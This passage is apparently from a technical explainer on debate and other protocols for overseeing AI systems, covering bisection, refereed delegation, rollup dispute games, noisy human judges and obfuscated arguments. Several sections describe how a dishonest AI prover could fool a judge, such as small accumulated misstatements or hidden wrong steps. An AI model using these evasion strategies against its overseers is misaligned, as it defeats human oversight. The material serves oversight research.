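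A proof of proximity guarantees only that some list close to the true one is acceptable, so Alice could rely on one altered list in one proof and a different one in the next. To prevent this, she starts by sending a *checksum* of each level, which is a short summary calculated from its entries. No two lists close to the true one have the same checksum, so she has to use the same version of each level in every proof.

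The table lists the resources used by all four of Chen and colleagues' protocols, including one for low-degree oracles. The length of the input is *n*, the number of oracle queries in the computation is ℓ, the number of levels is *d*, and the length of the longest chain of dependent steps is *D*. The first two protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ. Õ omits logarithmic factors and some terms that depend on the length of the queries and on the cryptography.

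| Setting | Judge's running time | Oracle queries | Rounds | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, non-adaptive queries | Õ(σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*)) | O(σ/ε) | Õ(*D*) | Any cheater |
| Robust, adaptive queries | Õ(σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*)) | Õ(σ*d*/ε) | Õ(*dD*) | Any cheater |
| Robust, adaptive queries, with cryptography | Õ(1/ε + *n*) | O(1/ε) | O(1) | Polynomial-time cheaters only |
| Low-degree oracle, adaptive queries | Õ(*n*) | 1 | Õ(1) | Polynomial-time cheaters only |

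Without cryptography, the judge's running time grows with the size of the computation, because of the term εℓ*D*. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth without cryptography by having the judge control the machine that runs Alice, who is a program. After Alice has worked out her list, the judge saves her state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for the next, so no answer can depend on the other questions. After a one-time preparation step, the judge needs about 1/ε queries and a running time close to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. The guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but not if she can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

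Guan and colleagues also question whether AI oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions. They point to recent results discovered by AI. If these hold up, they refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and allow a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Chen and colleagues' protocols rest on other unproven assumptions, about hash functions and lattice problems.

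Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether they fit a given digit, and the computation took a majority vote over many random sets of pixels. As the number of votes grew from 256 to 67 million, the judge's median number of queries stayed at about 76, with an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The judge saved time only above roughly seven million votes, and at the largest sizes Alice took about 60 times as long as it took to run the computation.

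This was a favorable case, because an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ after 76 random checks suggests that about 30 percent of the votes had to be false before the result changed. A closer vote would be less robust, and a contract is hardly robust at all, because one bad clause is enough to spoil it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes, but not against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. If five lawyers vote on each of the 2,000 clauses, there are 10,000 answers, and three false ones can still get a bad clause approved. To find at least one of the three with 99 percent probability, the judge would have to check about 7,800 answers, far more than the 2,000 queries of a plain review.

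The protocols can also reject a true claim from an honest Alice. In training she would have to predict the lawyer's answers, as the debaters do. Suppose she gets 20 of the 10,000 wrong, too few to affect the output. With 459 random checks, the judge would still find at least one mistake about 60 percent of the time and reject her claim. The judge could tolerate a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. This problem follows from the protocol's rules and the same arithmetic as before. Chen and colleagues assume that an honest Alice can query the oracle itself.

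### One prover and a low-degree oracle

In Chen and colleagues' second setting, the computation may be as fragile as it likes, but the oracle has to be a polynomial of low degree over a large finite field. The judge can then query it at every point of the field, including the points that were missing before, and a single query is enough:

1. Alice runs the computation and finds a polynomial *G* that encodes her queries, so that *G*(1) is the first query, *G*(2) the second and so on. She finds a second polynomial *F* that encodes the answers in the same way, with *F*(*z*) = *O*(*G*(*z*)) at every point *z*.
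2. She sends cryptographic commitments to both polynomials.
3. She proves that the program gives the claimed output if it asks the queries in *G* and receives the answers in *F*.
4. The judge picks a random point *u*, and Alice reveals *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), with proofs that they match the commitments.
5. The judge asks the oracle for its value at *G*(*u*) and rejects if this is not *F*(*u*).

If Alice changes even one answer, *F* differs from *O*(*G*), and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. In a computation with a million queries and an oracle of degree 100, they can agree at no more than 10⁸ points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance that the judge picks one of those points is at most about 3 in 10³¹.

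Chen and colleagues suggest that the oracle could be a database such as the web, because any table of zeros and ones has a *low-degree extension*, a polynomial that matches the table at every entry and also has values everywhere else. With such an extension, IP = PSPACE holds again. But someone has to calculate the extension's values, and the formula that Guan and colleagues give for one standard type is a weighted sum of every entry in the database. For example, *x* + *y* − *xy* is the extension of a database with the four entries 0, 1, 1 and 1. Its value at (37, 58) was 70, but changing the first entry from 0 to 1 changes that value to 1.

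When the oracle is the web, the judge can't answer the one query by opening a page. Someone would have to hold a complete snapshot and process all of it for each query. The computation may be manageable, since a machine that performs 10¹² steps per second would need about 17 minutes for a snapshot of 10¹⁵ bits. But the judge would have to trust whoever runs that machine. Even if the operator published a cryptographic commitment to the snapshot and proved that each value follows from it, the judge would still need someone to vouch that the snapshot matches the pages. Any later edit to a page would also change the extension almost everywhere. An extension of human judgement is infeasible, because it would require a person's answer to every possible question of a given length.

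### Signed answers

Another way to do without Bob is to have the oracle digitally sign its answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that if the oracle signs each answer together with its question, a single prover can convince the judge of the result of any oracle-aided computation. Alice collects the signed answers and gives a short proof that she has a complete record with valid signatures. The judge makes no oracle queries, and the computation doesn't need to be robust. The guarantee holds against cheaters who can't forge signatures or break the hash functions the proof uses.

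The judge has to trust the signer instead. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could sign answers from a database, the expert could personally sign their judgements, and the laboratory could sign experimental results. Alice needs a signed answer to every query in the computation and can't substitute predictions, so the work involved varies greatly between these cases. For the contract, the lawyer would have to answer all 2,000 questions, which is the work that debate was meant to avoid. A publisher or web archive could sign thousands of pages automatically, so the method looks better suited to checking whether a cited page contains a given passage.

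## How can a judge settle a long computation with a few trusted queries?

If one of the two debaters is honest, the judge can settle a computation that makes thousands of oracle queries with only one query of its own. The oracle must always give the same answer to the same question, but it doesn't have to sign its answers, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2023 for an honest debater limited to polynomial time.

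### An unequal contest

The theorems state the cost of a protocol as a triple (*P*, *V*, *q*): each honest debater runs in time *P*, and the judge runs in time *V* and makes *q* oracle queries. For inputs of length *n* and queries of length *l*, a debate is *doubly efficient* if

- *P* is polynomial in *n*,
- *V* grows in proportion to *l*, and no faster than in proportion to *n*,
- *q* grows more slowly than *n*, and ideally not at all.

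The limit *P* applies only to the honest side, but unlimited computing time gives a liar little advantage here. Alice may use it to choose the lie that is hardest to spot, but she can't change the oracle's answers or make a wrong step follow from the one before. Bob repeats the whole computation himself, so he can find the step where her version differs from his without being cleverer than she is.

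Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this justifies training the systems by self-play, because the debater on the true side always has a polynomial-time strategy that wins more than half the time.

### Bisection

The bisection protocol is the halving game with an oracle added. A program runs for *T* steps and uses *S* bits of memory, and Alice claims that it outputs 1. She states the program's state at the midpoint, Bob picks a half, and they repeat this until one step is left. If that step is an oracle query, the judge asks the oracle.

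Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), queries a lawyer 2,000 times, and has a true output of 0. The lawyer would answer no to the query at step 700,000, but Alice pretends the answer was yes and runs the program correctly from there, getting an output of 1. Her states match the true ones through step 699,999 and differ from step 700,000 on, because if any later state matched, the program would go on to output 0.

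Bob has also run the program, so he compares the state Alice claims at each midpoint with his own. If hers is wrong, he challenges the first half. Otherwise, he challenges the second half.

| Round | Disputed stretch | Midpoint | Alice's state there | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | True | Second half |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | False | First half |
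| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | True | Second half |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | False | First half |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | 699,999 | True | Second half |

After 20 halvings, only step 700,000 is left. The state before it contains the question, and the state after it contains Alice's false answer. The judge asks the lawyer whether that answer is correct. The lawyer says no, and Bob wins. The lawyer has spent ten minutes instead of more than 330 hours.

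Each honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time, where O(…) leaves out constant factors. The debater runs the program for a number of steps proportional to *T*, and simulating a step takes up to about log *T* time because the simulation must track a position in memory. The judge needs O(*S* log *T*) time to read about log *T* states of *S* bits each and check that they are possible states of the program.

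If the program uses 10,000 bits of memory, Alice's 20 states take up 200,000 bits, roughly ten pages of text. With a million bits of memory, they take up 20 million bits, about 20 times as long as a record with one bit per step. So bisection suits programs that keep little in memory, such as one that checks a contract clause by clause and remembers only whether all have passed so far.

For programs without an oracle, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best single-prover protocol they knew of, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. In that protocol, the judge needs time proportional to *S*² times some power of log *T*. Two debaters reduce *S*² to *S* with a much simpler protocol. In 2023 nobody knew whether a single prover could also reduce *S*² to *S*.

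### Pointing to one error in a transcript

The judge doesn't have to read whole states if Alice writes out the complete transcript at the start. Bob then names one step he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads those entries, works out the step and compares the result with Alice's. In the example, Bob names step 700,000. The judge reads the question and Alice's "yes", then asks the lawyer.

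Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this protocol as debate with cross-examination even though it needs no separate copies of Alice, because their definition also lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same idea for circuits.

An ordinary step depends on only a few bits, but an oracle query depends on the whole question, which can be up to *l* bits long. The address of each bit in the transcript takes about log *T* bits, so the judge's time is O(*l* log *T*), however much memory the program uses.

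| Protocol | Time for each honest debater | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection (Theorem 5.1) | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Full transcript (Theorem 5.3) | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |

In both protocols, O(1) means at most one query.

In the transcript protocol, Bob lists the entries that a step depends on, and the paper treats these entries as fixed by the program and the input. But which entries a program reads may depend on its earlier results, and a dishonest Bob could then send the judge to the wrong ones. As a sensible precaution that goes beyond the paper, Alice can note where each step's inputs come from, and Bob can challenge those notes too.

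In both protocols, a debater can lose because of a single honest mistake in predicting the oracle's answers. If Alice predicts each of the lawyer's answers with 99.9 percent accuracy and her mistakes are independent, she gets all 2,000 right only about 14 percent of the time. The rest of the time, Bob can win by pointing to one of her mistakes, even if it has no effect on the program's output. This follows from the rules of the protocol, and the theorems don't address it.

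### When Alice also proposes the solution

So far, both debaters have known which program to run on which input. But often the hard part is finding a solution to check, such as a plan, a proof or a draft contract. In the version with a witness, Alice first proposes a solution *w*. She and Bob then hold the transcript debate about a program *M* that checks whether *w* solves the problem *x*.

This covers the problems in NP, extended so that *M* may query the oracle as it checks *w*. If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice states a valid *w* and defends a correct transcript. If the true answer is no, *M* rejects every *w* she could state, so her transcript must contain an error that Bob can find. The judge needs the same resources as before. The theorem (7.1) gives the debaters' time as O(*T*), but its proof uses the time bound from the transcript protocol, which is O(*T* log *T*).

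Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The model has to produce a plan, justify each step and then carry it out. The plan and its justification are the witness. *M* is a set of instructions in ordinary language to check that every step is clearly justified and then execute the plan. Their example allows human answers to vary, but the debate has the same structure when those answers are fixed.

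The debaters' time limit doesn't include the search for *w*. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has this witness, although finding it may be infeasible. If a solution exists but she can't find it, she loses the debate, so her defeat shows only that her proposal failed.

A failed search is more dangerous when the claim is that something does not exist. Suppose Alice says that a contract has no loophole. The debaters can swap roles so that Bob has to produce a loophole as the witness. The judge can check the loophole Bob describes with one query. But if a loophole exists and Bob can't find it, the judge approves a bad contract, so soundness depends on Bob's ability to search. This application is an inference from the theorem.

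### What Alice has to write down

The theorems require a complete argument of polynomial length that a person could check step by step, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation of their results. The debaters must be able to write out the argument, even though the judge will read almost none of it. A language model's transcript is the text it produces, and a million tokens come to about 750,000 words, which a model can write but few people would want to review.

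A very capable AI system may do polynomial-time computations that have no such argument. For example, a neural network may recognize a strong move in Go. It can output every multiplication that led to its choice, and a judge could check any one of them. That would establish that the network selects the move, but not that the move is good. To debate whether it is good, Alice needs a chain of reasons whose steps a person can assess, and she may not have one.

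The debaters in the 2018 model have unlimited computing time, so the model can handle some arguments that are too long to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some intermediate model could also handle such arguments while still giving the honest side an efficient strategy.

### Rival servers

Computer scientists had already used bisection to check the work of untrusted servers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a weak client who sends a program to several servers and wants the right answer even if only one of them is honest. If two servers report different results, then at some step they started in the same state and ended in different ones. The client finds that step by bisection and executes it.

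During the search, the servers send short hashes of their states instead of the states themselves. A common method is a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the pieces of a state in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. A server can later prove what a single piece was by revealing one hash per level. Suppose a program runs for a million steps with a million bits of memory, and each hash has 256 bits. Two servers together send about 10,000 bits during the search, and then about 5,000 bits for each piece of memory that the disputed step uses. In the bisection protocol above, the judge would have to read 20 million bits.

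This saving weakens the guarantee, because a server with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same hash. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols are secure even against such an opponent.

The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype called Quin, which handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. The paper also gives a single-round protocol for a restricted class of computations. That protocol relies on turning logic into arithmetic, so it probably wouldn't work with an oracle added.

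Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, extend the idea to a case much closer to an oracle query. A researcher has two AI models that predict how proteins interact, and wants to know which is more accurate. Finding the true answer for one protein takes an expensive experiment. To measure accuracy to within one percentage point without help, the researcher would need on the order of 10,000 experiments. With two rival provers, one is enough:

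1. The researcher picks a random sample of proteins and sends it to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the true results and the two models' predictions.
3. If the provers disagree about any value, the researcher picks one such value and checks it.
4. The researcher accepts everything reported by the prover who was right, and chooses the model with fewer errors.

The provers still have to know the experimental results, so the protocol moves most of the work of obtaining them to the provers. It also discredits a prover completely after one wrong value. That is fair to a liar, but an honest prover who makes a single mistake may lose to a dishonest one.

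### Disputes on a blockchain

Bisection already protects large sums of money. Every computer in a blockchain network such as Ethereum has to repeat each computation, which makes computing there expensive. A *rollup* posts its transactions to the blockchain but runs them elsewhere, and then posts claims about the results. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, proposed settling disputes about such claims as follows:

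1. One party posts a claim about the result of a computation, along with a deposit.
2. Anyone on a list of approved managers can challenge the claim by posting a deposit too.
3. The claimant splits the claim into two halves, and the challenger picks one. They repeat this until a single instruction is left.
4. The claimant submits a proof that the instruction was executed correctly, and the blockchain checks it.
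5. The loser forfeits the deposit. Half goes to the winner and half to the operators of the blockchain.

Each move has a deadline, and a party who misses it loses. In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe the version that Arbitrum deployed in 2020 and say its two-party game differs little from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocol.

These systems also had to deal with challengers who lose on purpose. In the 2018 design, the blockchain drops a challenged claim even if the claimant wins, and the claimant has to submit it again. Otherwise an attacker could get a false claim accepted by having an accomplice challenge it and lose. In the version deployed in 2020, accomplices could still cause long delays by defending the true claim and losing one game after another as slowly as possible. Arbitrum therefore allowed only a limited group of known parties to take part.

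BoLD, the replacement, makes each party commit at the start to the entire history of the computation. Only one set of midpoints fits a given commitment, so any honest party can take over defending a true claim, even if the party that began the defense was an accomplice. AI developers could probably borrow this idea, because a full transcript commits Alice in the same way. Several systems could then search the transcript for errors, and only one would have to be honest. The judge might then need one query per challenger.

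*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that BoLD went live on Ethereum on February 12, 2025. An honest party must post at most about 60 transactions in a dispute, while an attacker who got a false claim accepted might steal around $10 billion. In 2026 Arbitrum announced plans to add cryptographic proofs from a single prover, which could cut the withdrawal wait from seven days to hours. The dispute game would remain as a fallback in case no proof arrives.

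The last step of a rollup dispute is an instruction with public rules, so a machine can check it. This is also why single-prover proofs are an option for rollups. Arbitrum's record is good evidence that bisection is practical for ordinary programs, but it isn't evidence about whether a person would answer the final question correctly.

### Honest parties that disagree

In bisection, any difference between two runs counts as proof that somebody is wrong. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation, only one history can be correct because the computation is deterministic. Many AI programs are not deterministic, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Verde* when they adapted refereed delegation to training and running neural networks.

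The protocol first finds the training step at which two servers diverge, and then the single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication, where they first disagree. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. But computers round numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest servers can therefore get different results, and the referee would wrongly rule that one of them cheated.

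Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that makes all chips do arithmetic in the same order. The library made a language model with a billion parameters about 60 percent slower. Including the duplicated work, checking a result this way takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs. Debates about human judgement have no equivalent of this library, because developers can't make two lawyers give the same answer to the same question.

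## What changes when the oracle's answers vary?

Two competent lawyers can read clause 212 and disagree about its effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list noisy human judgement first among the problems with earlier models of debate. In the second version of their model, the oracle is *stochastic*, meaning it answers "yes" to each question with some probability, and asking again gives an independent answer. They suggest thinking of each query as asking a randomly chosen person for their opinion. Developers already treat ratings this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models on people's preferences.

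With a stochastic oracle, the full review *M* may approve a contract on one run and reject it on another. The model therefore counts a claim as true if *M* outputs 1 with probability above two thirds, and as false if the probability is below one third. The theorem doesn't cover claims in between.

This changes the contract example even before any debate begins. Suppose a contract has no bad clauses and 99.9 percent of lawyers would approve each clause. The full review, which asks one lawyer per clause, then approves the contract only about 14 percent of the time, so the contract counts as unsound under the model. For the contract to count as sound, about 99.98 percent of lawyers would have to approve each clause.

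### Small errors that add up

If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, Alice must get at least one step plainly wrong to defend a false claim, and Bob can point to that step. If the answers vary, the steps involve probabilities, and Alice can misstate many of them so slightly that no single step looks wrong.

Suppose 99.94 percent of lawyers would approve each clause. The full review then approves the contract 30 percent of the time, so Alice's claim that the contract is sound is false. But she says 99.99 percent would approve each clause, which would make the review's approval rate 82 percent. The dispute over any one clause is whether six lawyers in 10,000 would object or only one. If the judge asks 100 lawyers about that clause, they will most likely all approve it, whichever figure is right.

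In general, errors of about 1/*T* in the stated probabilities can add up to a wrong verdict over *T* steps. A judge who checks only one step would therefore have to measure its probability to within about 1/*T*. That takes at least about as many oracle answers as the full review, and far more if the oracle's answers are evenly split.

### The Lipschitz condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to computations that are not too sensitive to small shifts. A program *M* is *K-Lipschitz* at an oracle *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′ and every input *x*,

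|P[*M*ᴼ(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*ᴼ′(*x*) = 1]| ≤ *K* · max |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|,

where the maximum is over all questions *z*. If *K* is 5 and no answer's probability moves by more than one percentage point, the probability that *M* outputs 1 moves by at most five points.

For an AND over *T* near-certain answers, *K* is close to *T*. Suppose every lawyer would approve all 2,000 clauses, so the review always approves the contract. If the probability of approval for each clause falls from 1 to 0.9999, the review's approval rate falls from 1 to about 0.82. This drop is over 1,800 times the drop for each clause, and the ratio gets closer to 2,000 for smaller shifts. This is close to the worst case, since *K* is at most proportional to the number of steps.

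A majority vote is much less sensitive. Suppose *M* asks *T* questions, each with a two-thirds probability of a "yes", and outputs the majority answer. If *T* is large, *M* almost always outputs 1. To reverse that output, each answer's probability has to fall from 2/3 to just below 1/2, a shift of slightly more than 1/6. The probability that *M* outputs 1 then falls by almost 1, which is just under 6 times the shift in each answer's probability. Smaller shifts give lower ratios. If each answer's probability falls to exactly 1/2, the probability that *M* outputs 1 falls by at most 1/2, a ratio of 3. *K* is about 5.2 for 2,001 answers and 5.9 for a million, and it never exceeds 6.

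Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly compare the average of *n* answers with their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". One changed answer barely moves the average but always flips the XOR. They argue that asking for such a fragile statistic is hardly meaningful, because any practical measurement of people's opinions contains small errors. This argument is convincing for the XOR, but less so for the contract review. The review is just as fragile, yet a customer has good reason to want all 2,000 clauses to be sound.

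Asking several lawyers about each clause makes the review more robust. Suppose 90 percent of lawyers approve a good clause and 10 percent approve a bad one. If *M* takes the majority answer of 15 lawyers on each clause, it makes 30,000 queries, approves a good contract about 93 percent of the time, and almost never approves one with a bad clause. A direct calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a *K* of about 13. Voting doesn't help if most lawyers are wrong about a clause, because the model defines the truth by their answers. *K* differs from Li and colleagues' ρ-stability, which concerns subclaims that may be wrong.

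### The protocol, step by step

The protocol of Theorem 6.2 sets *d* = 150*K*, rounded up, and treats misstatements smaller than 1/*d* as harmless. Alice claims that *M* outputs 1 with probability at least two thirds. She and Bob then produce one random run of *M*, bit by bit. For each bit:

1. Alice states the probability that the bit is 1, given the earlier entries it depends on. For an ordinary step this is 0 or 1. For an oracle query it is her forecast of how often the answer would be "yes".
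2. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither side can see the other's number before choosing its own.
3. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.47 and 0.81 add up to 1.28, which becomes 0.28.
4. The bit is 1 if the result is no larger than the probability Alice stated, and 0 otherwise. If she stated 0.75, then 0.28 makes the bit 1.
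5. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it. An honest Bob stops it if Alice's probability is too far from his own estimate.

If Bob stops the debate at an oracle query, the judge asks the oracle that question 192·*d*²·log 100 times. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from Alice's probability by 1/(4*d*) or more, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob stops the debate at an ordinary step, the judge computes that step without the oracle. If he never stops it, the last bit is the verdict and the judge makes no oracle queries.

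The joint random number keeps Alice from stating a correct probability of 75 percent and then choosing whichever answer suits her. The result in step 3 is uniformly random as long as at least one side picks its number uniformly at random, whatever the other side does.

To see why the protocol works, suppose Bob never stops the debate. The transcript is then a random run of *M* in which Alice's stated probabilities replace the oracle's. If they are all within 1/*d* of the truth, the Lipschitz condition guarantees that the probability of a favorable verdict is off by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150, so Alice gains almost nothing from small lies. If one is further off, an honest Bob will almost certainly notice and stop the debate there, and the judge's sample will probably expose the error.

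### Guarantees and costs

If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is false and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from *M* itself, which may give the wrong output up to a third of the time. An honest Alice can state every probability correctly and still lose because of the random draws. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the outcome more reliable, as before.

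| | Time for each honest debater | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers (Theorem 5.3) | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Varying answers (Theorem 6.2) | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

The resource requirements and guarantees are the same if Alice also has to propose the solution that *M* checks, provided she already has one (Theorem 7.2).

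The factor *K*² comes from sampling. To measure a probability ten times as precisely, the judge needs a hundred times as many answers, and the error it can tolerate is proportional to 1/*K*. The full review makes at most *T* queries, so debate saves queries on large problems only if *K*² grows more slowly than *T*. A majority vote meets this condition easily. The AND over 2,000 clauses does not, because *K*² is about four million, although a single query settles the same debate when the oracle's answers are fixed. These query counts apply to one particular protocol, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't prove that every protocol needs this many queries for fragile computations.

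### A meta-analysis on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use their question about caffeine and learning to illustrate this protocol. This time the researcher supplies the plan, which is for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones:

1. Search the literature for relevant studies.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
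3. Pool the results with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

The plan is the program *M*, and the existing literature is its input, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. Deciding whether a study has a "clear" flaw takes judgement, so each such decision is an oracle query. Alice carries out the plan and shows her evidence at each step, such as the passages that justify including a study.

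Suppose Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob thinks her estimate is wrong and stops the debate. Human raters then look at that study. If the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins the whole debate. Otherwise, Bob wins.

The raters' answers test Alice's forecast more than her decision. If 95 percent of them saw the flaw, she would lose, even though that result would support leaving the study out more strongly than her forecast did. Even if Bob lets her forecast stand, the random draw excludes the study only three times out of four.

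The paper doesn't estimate *K* for this example, but *K* must depend on how the evidence is spread across trials. If the conclusion rests on dozens of similar trials, any single trial hardly matters and *K* may be small. If the conclusion depends entirely on whether one large trial passes, *K* is 1. If it holds only when all 40 trials pass, and nearly every rater would approve each one, *K* is close to 40.

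### How large is the constant?

When *K* doesn't grow with *T*, the number of oracle queries is constant but large. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the judge needs 192 × 150² × log 100 answers to a single question, or about 19.9 million (the logarithm is natural, since it cancels against a power of *e* in the proof). At ten minutes each, those answers would take 3.3 million hours. Even a program that asks one question and outputs the answer has *K* = 1, though it needs only one query without a debate. For the majority vote, with *K* = 6, the judge needs about 716 million answers.

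The published protocol therefore saves queries only if the full review makes more than about 20 million × *K*² of them. In the caffeine example with *K* = 1, the raters' share has to be within 0.17 percentage points (1/600) of Alice's forecast. With 100 raters, chance alone would typically move the share by about four percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier work had not analysed the practical cost of human oversight, and the 2023 proof uses many more oracle answers than it needs. Three changes to the proof, none of them in the paper, greatly reduce that number while keeping the guarantees of 3/5 and 2/5.

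The first is a better bound on sampling errors. The proof uses the fact that a sample of *N* answers is off by *s* or more with probability below 2*e*^(−*s*²*N*/3). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, lowers the bound to 2*e*^(−2*s*²*N*), so a sixth as many answers give the same certainty.

The second is a different division of the error budget. *M* may approve a false claim up to 1/3 of the time, and the theorem lets Alice win up to 2/5 of the time, which leaves a margin of 10/150. The proof reserves 1/150 for the combined effect of small misstatements, 6/150 for large ones that escape detection and 3/150 for mistaken stops by Bob. The first share is the smallest, but the number of answers grows with its inverse square and only logarithmically as the other two shrink. Raising the first share to 5/150 and halving the other two reduces *d* from 150*K* to 30*K*.

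The third is to widen the thresholds. The proof only has to rule out misstatements of 1/*d* or more, but in the published protocol Bob already stops the debate at a difference of 1/(2*d*), and the judge has to measure the true probability to within 1/(8*d*). If Bob instead stops at 7/(8*d*) and the judge rules against Alice at 7/(16*d*), the judge only has to measure it to within 5/(16*d*).

| Version, for *K* = 1 | Oracle answers at the disputed step |
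|---|---|
| Published protocol | 19.9 million |
| With Hoeffding's inequality | 3.3 million |
| With the new error budget as well | 153,000 |
| With the wider thresholds as well | 24,400 |

The last figure is about 1/800 of the first, but a lawyer would still need over 4,000 hours to give 24,400 answers, about twelve times as long as the plain review of 2,000 clauses.

*K* can also exaggerate how fragile a computation is. The proof applies the Lipschitz condition only to shifts smaller than 1/*d*, but the majority vote's *K* is near 6 because of shifts larger than 1/6. In a vote over a million answers, shifts of up to 1/10 have almost no effect, so *d* = 10 would be enough. With the changes above, the judge would need about 2,700 answers instead of 716 million.

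The debaters also have to forecast very accurately. In the published protocol with *K* = 1, an honest Alice has to predict the share of "yes" answers to within 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. The changes relax this to about 0.4 points, which is still demanding when predicting how strangers will judge a study.

### What the computer-checked proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They note that the constants in the formalization differ from those in the paper and advise readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, states the theorem without a sample count and refers to a separate code file for the number of queries each player makes. So the computer check confirms that a protocol of this kind works,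 but not the formula 192·*d*²·log 100 or the figure of 20 million answers calculated from it.

The formal version is narrower than the paper in some ways. It counts only oracle queries as running time and leaves out memory. It also supplies the random numbers from outside, so it doesn't check the part of the protocol in which Alice and Bob generate them together.

In another respect, the formal version is slightly stronger, because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, while the paper requires it for every possible input. A meta-analysis based on many similar trials can therefore have a small *K* even if the same plan would be fragile on a different set of studies.

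The Lean statement gives 3/5 for both completeness and soundness, whereas the paper gives 3/5 and 2/5. Irving (2023) explains in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that both Lean figures are probabilities of success. If Alice wins with a false claim at most 2/5 of the time, an honest Bob wins at least 3/5 of the time. Irving adds that both figures only need to be above one half, since repeating the debate can raise them further. However, a dishonest Bob can stop every debate, and the judge then has to collect a full set of answers each time.

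## What if nobody can find the flaw in a false argument?

The protocols that need only a few oracle queries require Alice to write out her whole argument and Bob to repeat every step. Some arguments are too long for that. In *recursive debate*, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and Alice splits that one in turn, as in the halving game. The debaters write out only one path through the argument, so the full argument can be enormous. But Bob has to know which subclaim is false, and a dishonest Alice can split her claim so that neither of them knows.

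### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. To make the questions hard for the judges, they chose people who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of their words. Stricter rules and cross-examination dealt with that. In cross-examination, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer in the debater's place, since a person can't be copied.

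Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which hide a few wrong steps among many right ones. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied.

A judge can't just reject long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments often have the same form. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 statements before it was half complete. Where the debaters stopped, they disagreed at most about whether a statement was 100 or 96 percent certain. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

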